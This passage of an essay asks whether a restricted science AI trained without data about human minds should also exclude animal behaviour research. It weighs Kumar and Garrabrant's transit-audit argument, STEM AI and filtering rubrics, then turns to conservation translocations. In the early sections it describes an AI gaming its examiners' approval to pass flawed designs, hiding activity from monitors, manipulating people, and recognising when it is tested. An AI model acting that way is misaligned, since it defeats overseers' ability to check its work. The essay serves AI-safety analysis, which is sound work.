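# What a restricted science AI loses if its biology leaves out animal behaviour

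## Why a science AI might be kept from learning about minds

A restricted science AI is a proposed AI that would be highly capable in selected sciences but know little about human minds. Its developers would achieve this mainly by training it on physics, chemistry and engineering and excluding psychology, novels and social media. Some AI safety researchers expect that people could check such a system more reliably and that it would be worse at deceiving them.

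Suppose a developer has already decided that a science AI may learn organismal biology, the study of whole living things, including their anatomy, physiology, growth and reproduction. The developer must then decide whether to include research on animal behaviour. Leaving it out would make the AI less useful for conservation, pest control, livestock welfare and ecology, which all draw on that research. Including it may also have a drawback, because the theories that explain how a rat learns or why a hen takes fright also describe people. Weighing these drawbacks requires some idea of why anyone would want an AI to be ignorant of people.

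### The case against human models

Much of the case comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. At the time, Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A human model is anything inside an AI that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or will do. Modest human models already exist. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models that predict people's choices in laboratory tasks after training on Psych-101, a public collection of responses from published psychology experiments. According to its ethics statement, someone could misuse such models, but the abstract tasks they learned from limit the risk.

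In Kumar and Garrabrant's central example, engineers ask an advanced AI to design a transit system for a new city. They are not sure the AI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, on invented city data and then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to run the AI on the real city should depend heavily on whether it has a human model. If it knows about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good is probably good, since the AI had little else to work with. An AI that can also predict what engineers approve of could use those predictions to make a design look good, and the engineers cannot tell from their own approval whether it did.

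Suppose, for illustration, that half the designs the AI might propose are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI understood the engineers well enough to get 60% of bad designs through, that chance would drop to 60%, even though the engineers had looked just as hard. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence, because the AI's output now shares information with the judgement meant to check it, as when a pupil studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

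Keeping an AI ignorant of people does not remove the problem altogether. When engineers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure from an AI that works directly to win its examiners' approval. That seems right, since debugging cycles happen far less often than training steps.

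Present-day AI systems that give more accurate answers can get lower ratings from users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four sets of instructions, ranging from accuracy-first to flattery. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet users rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. This supports the premise of the transit argument, but the participants were members of the public discussing policy or polishing emails. The study did not test how well an audit by professional engineers would hold up.

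The same reasoning extends to things an AI might do that nobody asked for. Breaking into a secure computer, hiding activity from the people monitoring it, and persuading those people all become easier for a system that can predict which mistakes they make and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant put human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. This is more plausible for a general, capable system that can apply whatever it knows about people to any task than for a narrow one. A supermarket's forecast of ice-cream sales is a model of people, but no small change would enable it to manipulate them.

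Garrabrant has since put more weight on oversight. Engineers who inspect an AI's internal workings might learn to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people. Telling honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking looks much harder, so the safest restriction is to keep the AI from thinking about people at all. Behavioural tests can't easily replace this kind of inspection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model often recognises when it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

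Ordinary programming errors are another reason to keep an AI from learning about minds. A faulty system that pursues something abstract, such as solving puzzles, could be dangerous, but Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that the very worst outcomes require information about what people care about. If an AI's goal refers to human preferences and a bug reverses the sign, it will pursue what people most want to avoid. This happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped a second term in the training objective, so the text stayed fluent instead of collapsing into gibberish. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The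 model could not have learned this behaviour without information about what people dislike.

For a science AI, the audit argument probably matters most, because everything the system produces is a design or finding that people must judge. Each thing the AI learns about its examiners makes their audit somewhat less independent, so the problem is one of degree. Kumar and Garrabrant nevertheless advise developers to model people very well or not at all, and to choose early. That advice is hard to apply to animal behaviour research, which contains a good deal of information about people even though its subject is animals.

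### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, describes an AI whose designers have steered it away from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks on a user's orders. The entry calls the ban on understanding minds "a very severe restriction", but the hope is that a system that understands materials and technology very well could still do work of great importance. Its designers might build it to detect internally when a problem is becoming a problem about minds, and to pass that problem to the approved models. Or they might use only algorithms they understand and shape the system so that it has little ability to model people. The detection approach requires a reliable alarm for every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model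 something that humans partly affect. This would be hard to achieve in biology, where people partly affect every farm, fishery and pet.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed STEM AI, named after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in those subjects and use tools for examining its internals to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger thought such a model would be much less able to trick people, and that its work on problems like protein folding could bring enormous economic gains. Hubinger also listed weaknesses. A model confined to its sandbox could still build other models that reason about things outside it. It would be no help in aligning other AIs with people, since its safety depends on its not reasoning about people. And it might give the world powerful technology without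 any better way to control the AI that others then build.

The genie's designers restrict what the system may think about, whereas Hubinger starts by restricting what it learns from. Leaving out animal behaviour is a restriction of the second kind. There are also other ways to make a science AI safer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without being built to please or imitate people. He wrote in TIME that its model of the world might include what we know about human psychology. Under that plan, there is no reason to leave out animal behaviour.

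### Objections and replies

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract tasks contain some information about people. A transit problem concerns a system for human use, and a set of puzzles contains information about its designers. Biology papers contain more, since the choice of species alone reflects what people farm, fear and find charming. Developers can tolerate some of this information because their aim is to avoid particular dangers, and knowing that people keep cattle wouldn't enable an AI to talk an engineer out of a safety check. But a very capable system might infer much more about people from such details, and inspectors could find that knowledge harder to detect than knowledge from a psychology textbook. Developers therefore have to test for a human model after training and can't infer its absence from the training data.

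A system without human models is also harder to use. Somebody has to turn a vague wish into a precise task, and explicit instructions nearly always leave out something people care about. An AI that understands people can fill the gap. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this difficulty themselves and do not claim to have solved it. In some sciences, people can specify the task precisely enough themselves. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, works without a model of its users. Relying on people to specify the task is less convincing for a nature reserve, whose success depends partly on farmers, tourists and poachers.

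A sceptical commenter on the Arbital entry raises two further objections. The first is that it would be "shocking" if developers accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The size of that loss depends on what they leave out. The second is that something is deeply wrong with a method of control if it fails as soon as the AI starts thinking about people. This is a reason not to rely on ignorance alone, but it is a weaker objection to ignorance as one safeguard among several, provided the others do not fail for the same reasons.

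Current AI models are trained on much broader data than a restricted science AI would be. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The sources include Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, and conversations with users of the company's products. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, states that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". It also lists preference data, which typically record which of several answers a rater liked best. Training on human ratings would undo much of the filtering, because it directly teaches a model what people approve of. The developer of a restricted science AI would therefore have to score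 it largely on measured results, such as whether a predicted protein shape matches the real one.

The restricted science AI is thus only a proposal, but developers already use filtering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

### Why animal behaviour is a borderline case

Behavioural science here means research on what individual animals do and why. It is part of biology, but people are animals too, and much of its theory applies to them with little change. The developer is concerned with entanglement, the degree to which learning a body of research helps a system predict human psychology. Four terms from the field show how the overlap arises.

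Ethology is the study of animal behaviour as it occurs naturally. An ethologist studying a blackbird's song can ask what triggers it, how the bird came to sing it as it grew up, how it benefits the bird, and how singing evolved in its ancestors. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out these four questions in 1963. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, sorts them into two about how a mechanism works and develops and two about evolution. The questions are not specific to birds. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* applies them to psychiatry, and *An "Eight Perspectives" framework to describe complex psychobehavioral phenomena* extends them to complex human behaviour. Tinbergen, Konrad Lorenz and Karl von Frisch won the 1973 Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine. *Where Is Ethology Heading?* recounts that Tinbergen remarked on the surprise that it had gone to "mere animal watchers".

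Habituation is the fading of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Pigeons on a railway platform stop flying up at each train, and a family that moves in beside the line soon stops noticing the noise. *Habituation to pain*, a review of studies on healthy people, uses a standard definition that excludes fading caused by tired senses or muscles, which leaves a simple form of learning. *Human cold habituation* notes that both animals and humans habituate to repeated stresses such as noise and unfamiliar surroundings.

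Conditioning is learning that one event predicts another, or that an action brings a reward or a punishment. A dog that runs to the door when it hears its lead jingle has learned that the sound means a walk. A dog that sits because sitting has earned it biscuits has learned that an action brings a reward. Ethologists did not discover these rules. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* contrasts ethology, which focuses on natural settings and evolution, with behaviourism, a separate school of research that arose mainly in Russia and the United States. Dog trainers now draw on both. People learn in these ways too, which is why they reach for a buzzing phone.

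An affective state is an animal's emotional or mood-like condition, such as the fear of a dog that trembles during fireworks. The dog cannot report how it feels, so researchers must infer its state from behaviour, physiology and tests of cognition, as *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* explains. *A functional framework for a comprehensive study of welfare in fishes* sets out one approach, based on rewards, which an animal works to obtain, and punishers, which it works to avoid. An animal enters a positive state when it receives or expects a reward, or when an expected punishment fails to come. Receiving or expecting punishment produces a negative state, as does losing an expected reward. The scheme applies as well to people, such as an office worker waiting to hear about a bonus, as it does to fish.

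Research on animal emotion has also borrowed ideas from the study of people. *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication* traces its frameworks to human psychology, and *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explicitly adopts "existing, human-focused terms", while leaving open whether animals consciously feel the states those terms describe. A developer who removed psychology from the training data but kept this literature would still include some psychology, although other branches of behavioural science overlap with it far less.

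## Sorting behaviour research by what it reveals about people

Library and publisher labels are a poor guide to how much a study of animal behaviour reveals about people, because they mostly show which discipline the work belongs to. A developer who wanted to remove only the most revealing research would probably still start with them, since dropping everything under psychology and keeping everything under zoology would take little time.

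### Why existing subject labels fall short

Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary the US National Library of Medicine uses to index biomedical papers, treats animal behaviour largely as psychology. The library's heading *Behavior, Animal* (2025) is in a long list of kinds of behaviour that also includes Child Behavior, Consumer Behavior and Smoking. Its heading for the discipline, *Ethology* (2026), appears beside Psychiatry and Psychology. A filter that removed everything under these headings would also remove research on how pigeons find their way home.

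Removing only the animal behaviour heading would leave a lot of relevant research in place. Indexers use *Conditioning, Psychological* (2026) for both humans and animals, so studies of a rat learning to press a lever and of a patient learning to fear the dentist's drill get the same heading. *Habituation, Psychophysiologic* (2026) has three positions in MeSH, two under psychology and one under physiology. Social behaviour and exploration have their own headings outside the animal one. A filter could combine topics with MeSH's separate tags for humans and animals, but those tags only give the species studied, and many researchers study rats to understand people.

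Libraries that use the Dewey Decimal system divide animal behaviour between zoology and comparative psychology. *Dewey Decimal Classification*, an introduction by OCLC, which maintains the system, explains that Dewey follows disciplines, so one subject may appear in several classes. LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing website, uses a scheme derived from Dewey. It puts animal habits and behaviour (*MDS 591.5*) and animal learning (*MDS 591.514*) under zoology, but it also has a class for comparative psychology, which covers animal intelligence and emotions. Its zoology class includes Robert Ardrey's *The Territorial Imperative*, which is about the animal origins of property and nations, so a filter that kept zoology would keep this book.

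The Library of Congress entry for animal behaviour, which a Finnish vocabulary service reproduces as ONKI's *Animal behavior* (1986), comes under both zoology and animal psychology, but the library shelves the books with zoology. Governments that report their research spending use a much coarser scheme, the OECD's *Revised Field of Science and Technology (FOS) Classification in the Frascati Manual* (2007). It groups the biological side of behavioural science with zoology and insect research, and classes psychology as a social science. Of these schemes, it comes closest to the line a developer wants. But it puts husbandry and pets under agriculture, so a developer who kept the natural and agricultural sciences would include studies of dogs and their owners.

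Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journals accept them, sort this research no more neatly. The biology server bioRxiv has a category called Animal Behavior and Cognition. ScienceCast's *Animal Behavior and Cognition*, a listing under the same name, includes papers on bumblebee vision, curiosity in wolves and dogs, and a treatment for stressed mice. In 2017 the bioRxiv category also included a study of whether 584 women's taste in male faces changed with their hormones. EcoEvoRxiv's *Preprints*, a listing on a server for ecology and evolution, puts a paper on heat stress in bumblebees under Social and Behavioral Sciences, but not a paper by Cédric Sueur and Jean-Louis Deneubourg on how human and animal social networks evolve. Filtering out that label would remove the bumblebee paper and keep the one that covers human networks.

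Sorting by journal fails for a similar reason. The *Submission guidelines* of *Learning & Behavior* invite work on "human and nonhuman animals", and according to a journal guide from Cirad, a French agricultural research organisation, *Animal Behaviour* also covers humans. This overlap arose because ethology had largely merged by the end of the twentieth century with comparative psychology, an American tradition of testing different species on standard laboratory tasks.

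The labels still help a developer find behaviour research, but to sort it, someone has to ask how each paper could help a system predict people. A paper might describe laws of learning that also apply to people, set out a theory that also fits how people deal with each other, compare animals with people directly, or contain data about people.

### Laws of learning that people share

A textbook can teach conditioning without mentioning an animal. Macmillan's *4.1 Classical Conditioning* introduces the idea through human reflexes, such as blinking at a bright light or salivating at the taste of lemon juice. Researchers who study animals use the same idea and often the same equation.

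Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known version in 1972. According to their rule, an animal learns from an event in proportion to how much the event surprises it:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly a cue, such as a tone, leads the animal to expect an outcome, such as food. ΔV is the change in V after one trial. λ is the highest expectation the outcome can support, which here is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the total expectation from all the cues present, so λ − ΣV measures surprise. The speed of learning depends on α, which reflects how noticeable the cue is, and β, which depends on the outcome.

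Suppose that α times β is 0.3 and that food follows the tone every time.

| Trial | Expectation before | Surprise | Change | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | +0.10 | 0.76 |

The animal learns less on each trial because the food surprises it less. If the food then stops, λ falls to 0 and the changes become negative, so expectation drops to 0.53 after one trial without food and to 0.37 after two.

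The rule also predicts that an animal will learn little about a new signal if a familiar one already leads it to expect food. Suppose that on the fifth trial a light comes on together with the tone, and food still follows. The tone already produces an expectation of 0.76, so the surprise is only 0.24 and the light gains 0.07. If the light and tone had appeared together from the start, the light would have gained 0.30 on its first trial. The psychologist Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in rats in the 1960s. Rats that already knew a noise meant a shock learned very little about a light that was later paired with the noise.

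People show blocking too. In 1984 Anthony Dickinson, David Shanks and John Evenden had people fire shells at tanks crossing a minefield in a video game. Players who had first watched the mines destroy tanks gave their own shells less credit. In a 1988 study by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, students learned to diagnose invented diseases from lists of symptoms, and a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicted their judgements well. Conditioning can also shift attitudes. The encyclopedia article *Classical conditioning* describes an experiment in which people rated a nationality as more pleasant after researchers had paired its name with something positive.

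To fit the rule to one subject, researchers try many learning speeds, calculate what the subject would do at each, and keep the speed whose predictions best match what the subject did. The method and equation are the same for a rat's lever presses and a student's button presses, though the best-fitting speeds differ.

A science AI could use this to learn something about its examiners. An engineer might have learned over many reviews that a green status light means a sound design. If the company then installs a second, more reliable indicator beside it, the engineer will learn little about the new one as long as the two agree, just as Kamin's rats learned little about the added light. An AI that knew this rule, and knew that it applied to people, could predict which indicator the engineer would neglect.

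That is a human model, but a crude one that includes nothing about what the engineer believes or how to win an argument with them. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner hoped such laws would explain much more. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he wrote in 1938 that he expected rats and people to differ only in complexity and verbal behaviour. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in a scathing review that stimulus and reward could not explain language. Verbal behaviour is a large exception here, because an AI would mostly have to use language to talk an examiner out of a safety check.

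### Theories of signalling, deception and cooperation

In the Kalahari Desert, a bird called the fork-tailed drongo gives false alarm calls and steals the food that meerkats abandon as they run for cover. When a meerkat stops responding to one kind of call, the drongo tends to switch to another, often copied from a different species. Behavioural ecologists have a simple explanation for why the meerkats keep falling for it. Running is worthwhile whenever

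p × L > c

where p is the chance that the alarm is true, L is the loss from ignoring a true alarm and c is the cost of running for nothing. If death is as bad as losing 500 meals, and each false alarm costs one meal, a meerkat should run as long as more than 1 alarm in 500 is true. That leaves the drongo a great deal of room to lie.

This inequality applies to an office worker who hears a fire alarm, or an engineer deciding whether to act on an AI's warning, as much as to a meerkat. The drongo's trick of varying its calls would also work on people, who habituate to repeated warnings. For a developer worried about deception, this kind of research matters more than the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because it is about how one party gets another to act on false information. People have already applied the theory, for example in a conservation trial that taught predators to ignore the smell of nesting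 birds.

Research on how animals understand one another is closer still to human psychology. The term "theory of mind", meaning the ability to work out what others believe and want, comes from a 1978 paper about chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Psychologists later designed tests of it for young children. The primatologist Frans de Waal, whose history of the field the Asterisk essay draws on, argues that theory of mind best explains apes' political manoeuvring. A detailed account of ape politics therefore contains examples of one mind modelling another, which is much of what the developer hopes to keep out.

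This kind of theory is difficult to filter by keyword, because a developer could replace every "meerkat" with "receiver" and every "drongo" with "sender" without changing the argument.

### Comparisons with people and data about them

Many researchers say they study animals to learn about people. According to PeerJ's list of editors, *Advisory Board and Editors Animal Behavior*, the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa studies the minds of chimpanzees to trace the evolutionary origins of the human mind. Medical researchers compare animals with people for practical reasons. One of the mouse papers in the ScienceCast listing tests prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress in people, on mice that other mice had repeatedly defeated.

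These comparisons tend to appear in a paper's introduction and discussion, so a developer could delete those parts and keep the methods and results. This would lose less than dropping the whole paper, but some comparisons would remain, because the choice of task and terms such as "depression-like behaviour" also imply them.

Other studies contain data about people. A researcher who tests whether dogs follow a pointing finger has to record what both the person and the dog did. Studies of stockpeople, the workers who handle farm animals, may include questionnaires about their attitudes. Research on conflict with wolves or elephants may ask farmers how many losses they will tolerate and whether they trust the authorities. Such answers are ordinary social science data, even if the paper appears in a conservation journal. MeSH helps somewhat here, because the National Library of Medicine lists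 Human-Animal Interaction as a separate heading.

The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An investigation, summarised in the Asterisk essay, found that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and body language. Explaining how the horse succeeded therefore also means explaining how people give away the answer they are hoping for. The case is also a small version of the problem in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, because Hans satisfied the examiners without being able to add, and his owner sincerely believed in his abilities.

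### What researchers have measured

If animal research taught AI systems a lot about people, one might expect to see evidence in studies that transfer models between animals and people. Most of these studies transfer models from people to animals.

In 2024 Artem Abzaliev and colleagues found that a model first trained on human speech was better at classifying dog barks than the same kind of model trained on barks alone. In *Meow-Omni 1*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used about 10,800 examples to adapt a general text, image and sound model to cats. The adapted model chose a cat's intention correctly from four options 71% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The questions paired video with sensor readings from other sessions that had the same intention label, so the result doesn't show that the model could identify one cat's intention at one moment. Knowledge of people transferred imperfectly,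 however. Hu and colleagues report that models trained overwhelmingly on human data often misclassify a cat's signals as generic animal noise.

Sometimes research on animal behaviour shares only its methods with research on people. Hu and colleagues describe AVES, a model of animal sounds whose design is based on HuBERT, a speech model, but which learned from a large collection of unlabelled audio. Its success shows that similar software can process both animal sounds and speech, but not that a recording of gibbons would help a system understand a conversation.

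Research methods and findings pass between human and animal studies in both directions in computational psychiatry, a field that fits equations like the Rescorla–Wagner rule to patients' choices. In one common test, people tell apart two very similar images, and correct answers for one of them earn a reward three times as often. Most people come to favour the better-rewarded answer, but people with depression tend to do so less. Researchers later adapted the test for rats, using tones. Work on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, moved from animals to people. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys and found that they responded to surprise much as the learning equations require. Brain scans later showed similar signals in people.

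The dopamine work is good evidence that animal research can improve the science of human minds. But this took many years and scientists who checked each idea on people. A science AI with no human data could form the same hypotheses but not check them. It might still get some of them right, especially if it learned from its other biology texts that people are primates with very similar brains.

In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) tested thirteen language models on nine tasks from rodent laboratories, including mazes, a lever box and a chamber where the animal must move to avoid a shock. Each model saw the apparatus as a text-character map. It could step forward, turn or stay put, and had to discover the goal from its rewards. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with roughly 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. The comparison with rodents is loose because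 Bugaud estimated their scores from published experiments with different procedures, and counted each model's best result from three ways of drawing the map.

Models trained mostly on human text did well on tasks designed for rats, but their scores do not show that papers about rats help a model to predict people, or that the models had learned anything from the rodent literature. Their instructions included advice to repeat actions that brought a reward and change those that brought a penalty, which is most of what an animal learns in a lever box.

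Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well two otherwise identical models, one trained with animal behaviour papers and one without, predict what people do. Until someone runs that experiment, any estimate of entanglement is a judgement based on what the papers contain.

### What other subjects would teach anyway

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that removing animal research would achieve little, because the shared laws are simple and appear in subjects that a restricted science AI would need. In 1960, twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published essentially the same rule as a way to adjust electronic circuits. Computer scientists have since built the field of reinforcement learning on programs that learn from the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. Game theory likewise covers the mathematics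 of signalling and cooperation.

Bugaud's results support this objection. One of the comparison programs in *CheeseBench* combined a simple route planner with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps a score for each action in each situation and moves that score towards the reward received. Without any training on text, the program succeeded in 98% of trials in the lever box and 100% in the shock-avoidance chamber, but 0% in the mazes. So the basic principle of conditioning is easy to get from computer science, although it is not enough on its own for tasks like the mazes.

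The objection is strong when the equation is in the training data anyway, because deleting every rat paper that uses it then makes the AI less useful and withholds very little from it. But an engineering textbook presents the equation as a way to adjust a machine. Animal research adds that living brains follow something like it, with typical learning speeds and known exceptions. Human brains are among those most like a rat's, so an AI without this research would have the equation but much less reason to apply it to its examiners.

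Economics is a weaker example than game theory. It includes theories of signalling, such as Michael Spence's 1973 account of why employers value degrees, but economics is about people, and a developer who excluded psychology would presumably exclude it too. The objection also does not apply to explicit comparisons or data about people. Computer science courses do not teach how farmers feel about wolves, or how a horse read the answer from a questioner's face.

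The simple laws could also reveal only a limited amount about people. Marcel Binz and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model trained on Psych-101, their collection of human responses, predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. The standard equations evidently miss much of what people do, even in simple laboratory tasks. The laws of learning are therefore the least worrying of the four kinds of information, and the developer should give them the least weight.

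### A scoring rubric

The developer can turn these judgements into a rough score. For each branch of research, a reader gives 0 to 3 points for each kind of information about people. A score of 0 means a typical paper contains none of it, 1 means it appears in passing, 2 means it makes up a substantial part of the paper, and 3 means it is the main subject. The reader then subtracts a point if subjects left in the training data already cover much the same information.

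The scores below are illustrative.

| Branch of research | Laws of learning | Shared theory | Comparison with people | Data about people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Animals interacting with people | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Emotion in other vertebrates | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Cognition in other vertebrates | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Vertebrate learning | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
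| Vertebrate social behaviour | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Other vertebrate behaviour, such as migration and feeding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Invertebrate behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Plants and population-level data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Vertebrate learning gets 2 points for its laws instead of 3 because the developer is keeping computer science, which contains the same equations. Social behaviour also loses a point because some of its laws appear in game theory, whereas research on animal cognition keeps all 3, since theory of mind has no close equivalent in engineering. Emotion research scores high on comparison because it borrows many of its concepts from human psychology, including those behind the mood tests that researchers give to farm animals. Population-level data are counts, ranges, survival rates, movement tracks and similar records that do not explain an individual's choices.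 They get a point because hunting returns and sightings by the public reveal a little about the people who supply them.

Adding up the points treats all four kinds of information as equally important, and a developer who is mainly worried about deception may disagree. Doubling the points for shared theory raises primates to 11 and cognition in other vertebrates to 9, and puts social behaviour ahead of learning. The same four branches stay at the top, which suggests the broad order does not depend much on the weights. It depends more on who does the scoring. Two people who know some psychology could use the existing subject labels to draw a random sample of, say, 50 papers from each branch, then score them independently. If their scores for a branch varied widely from paper to paper, the developer should split that branch before deciding what to do with it.

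### The four cuts

The scores suggest some natural places to stop. In order of severity, the developer could choose:

- **The light cut**, which removes research on animal cognition and emotion, and studies of primates and of animals interacting with people.
- **The middle cut**, which removes all of that plus research on vertebrate learning and social behaviour.
- **The vertebrate cut**, which removes all research on the behaviour of individual vertebrates and keeps invertebrate, plant and population-level research.
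- **The full cut**, which removes all behaviour research, including that on invertebrates.

Some research could be classified in more than one way. Studies of emotion-like behaviour in bees or problem-solving in octopuses count here as invertebrate research, so only the full cut removes them. A study of how sheep learn to avoid a poisonous plant is research on vertebrate learning, so the middle cut removes it, even if it comes from an agriculture department. Population-level data remain after all four cuts, but a paper that uses tracking data to explain why one wolf left its pack is about an individual vertebrate, so the vertebrate cut removes it if an earlier cut hasn't.

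The light cut removes the four branches that score 6 or more, and the middle cut also removes the two that score 4. The vertebrate cut fits the scores less well, because research on migration and feeding in vertebrates scores no higher than the invertebrate research it keeps. Its main attraction is that it would probably let less through by mistake, since a filter can recognise species names much more reliably than theories of deception.

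## Conservation: moving, training and protecting wild animals

Conservationists often move animals to save them. They may return a species to a place where it has died out, or add animals to a population that has become too small. These moves, known as translocations, are expensive and have often failed, and the people who run them often report trouble with the animals' behaviour.

### What goes wrong when people move animals

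*Conservation translocations* (Berger-Tal, Blumstein and Swaisgood, 2019) reviewed 293 reports on animal translocations. The International Union for Conservation of Nature publishes these reports so that managers can learn from each other's failures and successes, and each report lists the difficulties the project met. Of the 1,204 difficulties listed, the most common concerned the animals' behaviour (106), followed by monitoring the animals after release (96) and lack of money (95).

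Behaviour ranks first partly because some managers listed several behaviour problems for a single project. By share of projects it ranks third, at 27.6%, behind monitoring (32.8%) and money (32.4%). The review also measures how common a difficulty was, not how much damage it did, and it relies on what managers believed had gone wrong, though they may not always have recognised a behaviour problem as one. An earlier review of the reptile and amphibian projects in the same series did not mention behaviour, because managers had written about "dispersal" or "aggression" instead.

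Behaviour problems were much more common among reptiles, birds and mammals than among other animals. The breakdown of the 106 mentions below is converted from the review's percentages.

| Animals moved | Projects | Mentions of behaviour | Mentions per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertebrates | 28 | 3 | 11 |
| Fish | 35 | 4 | 11 |
| Amphibians | 20 | 3 | 15 |
| Reptiles | 37 | 15 | 41 |
| Birds | 66 | 31 | 47 |
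| Mammals | 106 | 50 | 47 |

Nearly all the behaviour problems that managers report involve vertebrates, though managers may simply see less of what a released fish or snail does. Most of the research a developer might remove is also about vertebrates.

Movement made up 45.3% of the behaviour problems, usually because animals left their release site. In one New Zealand project, most of the Hamilton's frogs went back to where they had come from. Animals may also abandon good habitat because it lacks the sights and smells of the place where they grew up. Managers can counter this by putting out food, playing recordings of the species' calls, or introducing captive animals to features of the new site before release. The light and middle cuts would keep most research on movement, but the vertebrate cut would remove it, along with research on foraging, which accounted for 10.4% of the problems.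 In one Australian project, bush stone-curlews starved within weeks of release because nobody had prepared them to find food in the wild.

Learning accounted for 16.0% of the problems, and competition and social behaviour for 8.5% each. Social problems can be hard to spot. Several attempts to move the endangered Stephens' kangaroo rat failed, and nobody blamed behaviour until managers consulted behavioural ecologists. These rodents live alone but get on better with familiar neighbours than with strangers. When researchers moved neighbours together, the animals produced 24 times as many pups in the first year.

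The same idea worked less well for black rhinos, which often kill newcomers. Before releasing new rhinos into a reserve, conservationists spread the newcomers' dung around it, hoping that the residents would treat the new rhinos as familiar neighbours. The first attempt failed, according to Blumstein's 2012 commentary *Tactical deception reduces predation on birds' eggs*. The middle cut would remove the research on territories and neighbours behind both projects, along with the work on learning. This would affect about a third of the behaviour problems in the review.

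Conservation would lose something even under the light cut, because some endangered animals are primates. Blumstein describes a breeding programme for pygmy lorises, small Asian primates, in which keepers let females get used to the scent of a chosen male. This made him more likely to father their young. The light cut would also remove research on how animals get used to people. Managers in Hawaii had to take some translocated monk seals back into captivity because the seals had lost their wariness of people, which was dangerous for both. To avoid this kind of problem, some breeding centres use puppets that look like adult birds to feed chicks.

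### Teaching predators to avoid cane toads

Australian authorities introduced the cane toad in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane. The toads didn't control the beetles, and they have since spread across the tropical north. Adult toads are so poisonous that a large lizard, crocodile or quoll (a small carnivorous marsupial) usually dies after trying to eat one. In many areas, populations of the floodplain monitor, a lizard that can weigh 7 kg, have fallen by 90% or more. Nobody has found a way to stop the toads, so researchers have tried to teach predators to avoid them.

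Conservationists use conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal eats something, feels sick and afterwards avoids that food. A single bad meal is sometimes enough to put a predator off one kind of prey for months.

A big lizard that eats a small toad gets sick, but one that eats a large toad dies. Large adults lead the invasion, and small toads appear only after those adults have bred, so the first toad a lizard eats often kills it. Researchers reverse this order by giving predators small live toads before the adults arrive, or toad meat with the poisonous parts removed and a nausea-inducing drug added.

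#### Monitor lizards

In *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards*, Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues (2017) fed eight captive monitor lizards a sausage each of minced toad containing lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and gave eight others a chicken neck each. Two days later, the trained lizards showed almost no interest in a live toad in a mesh box. One had clawed at the box 419 times in an hour before training and did not claw at it once afterwards.

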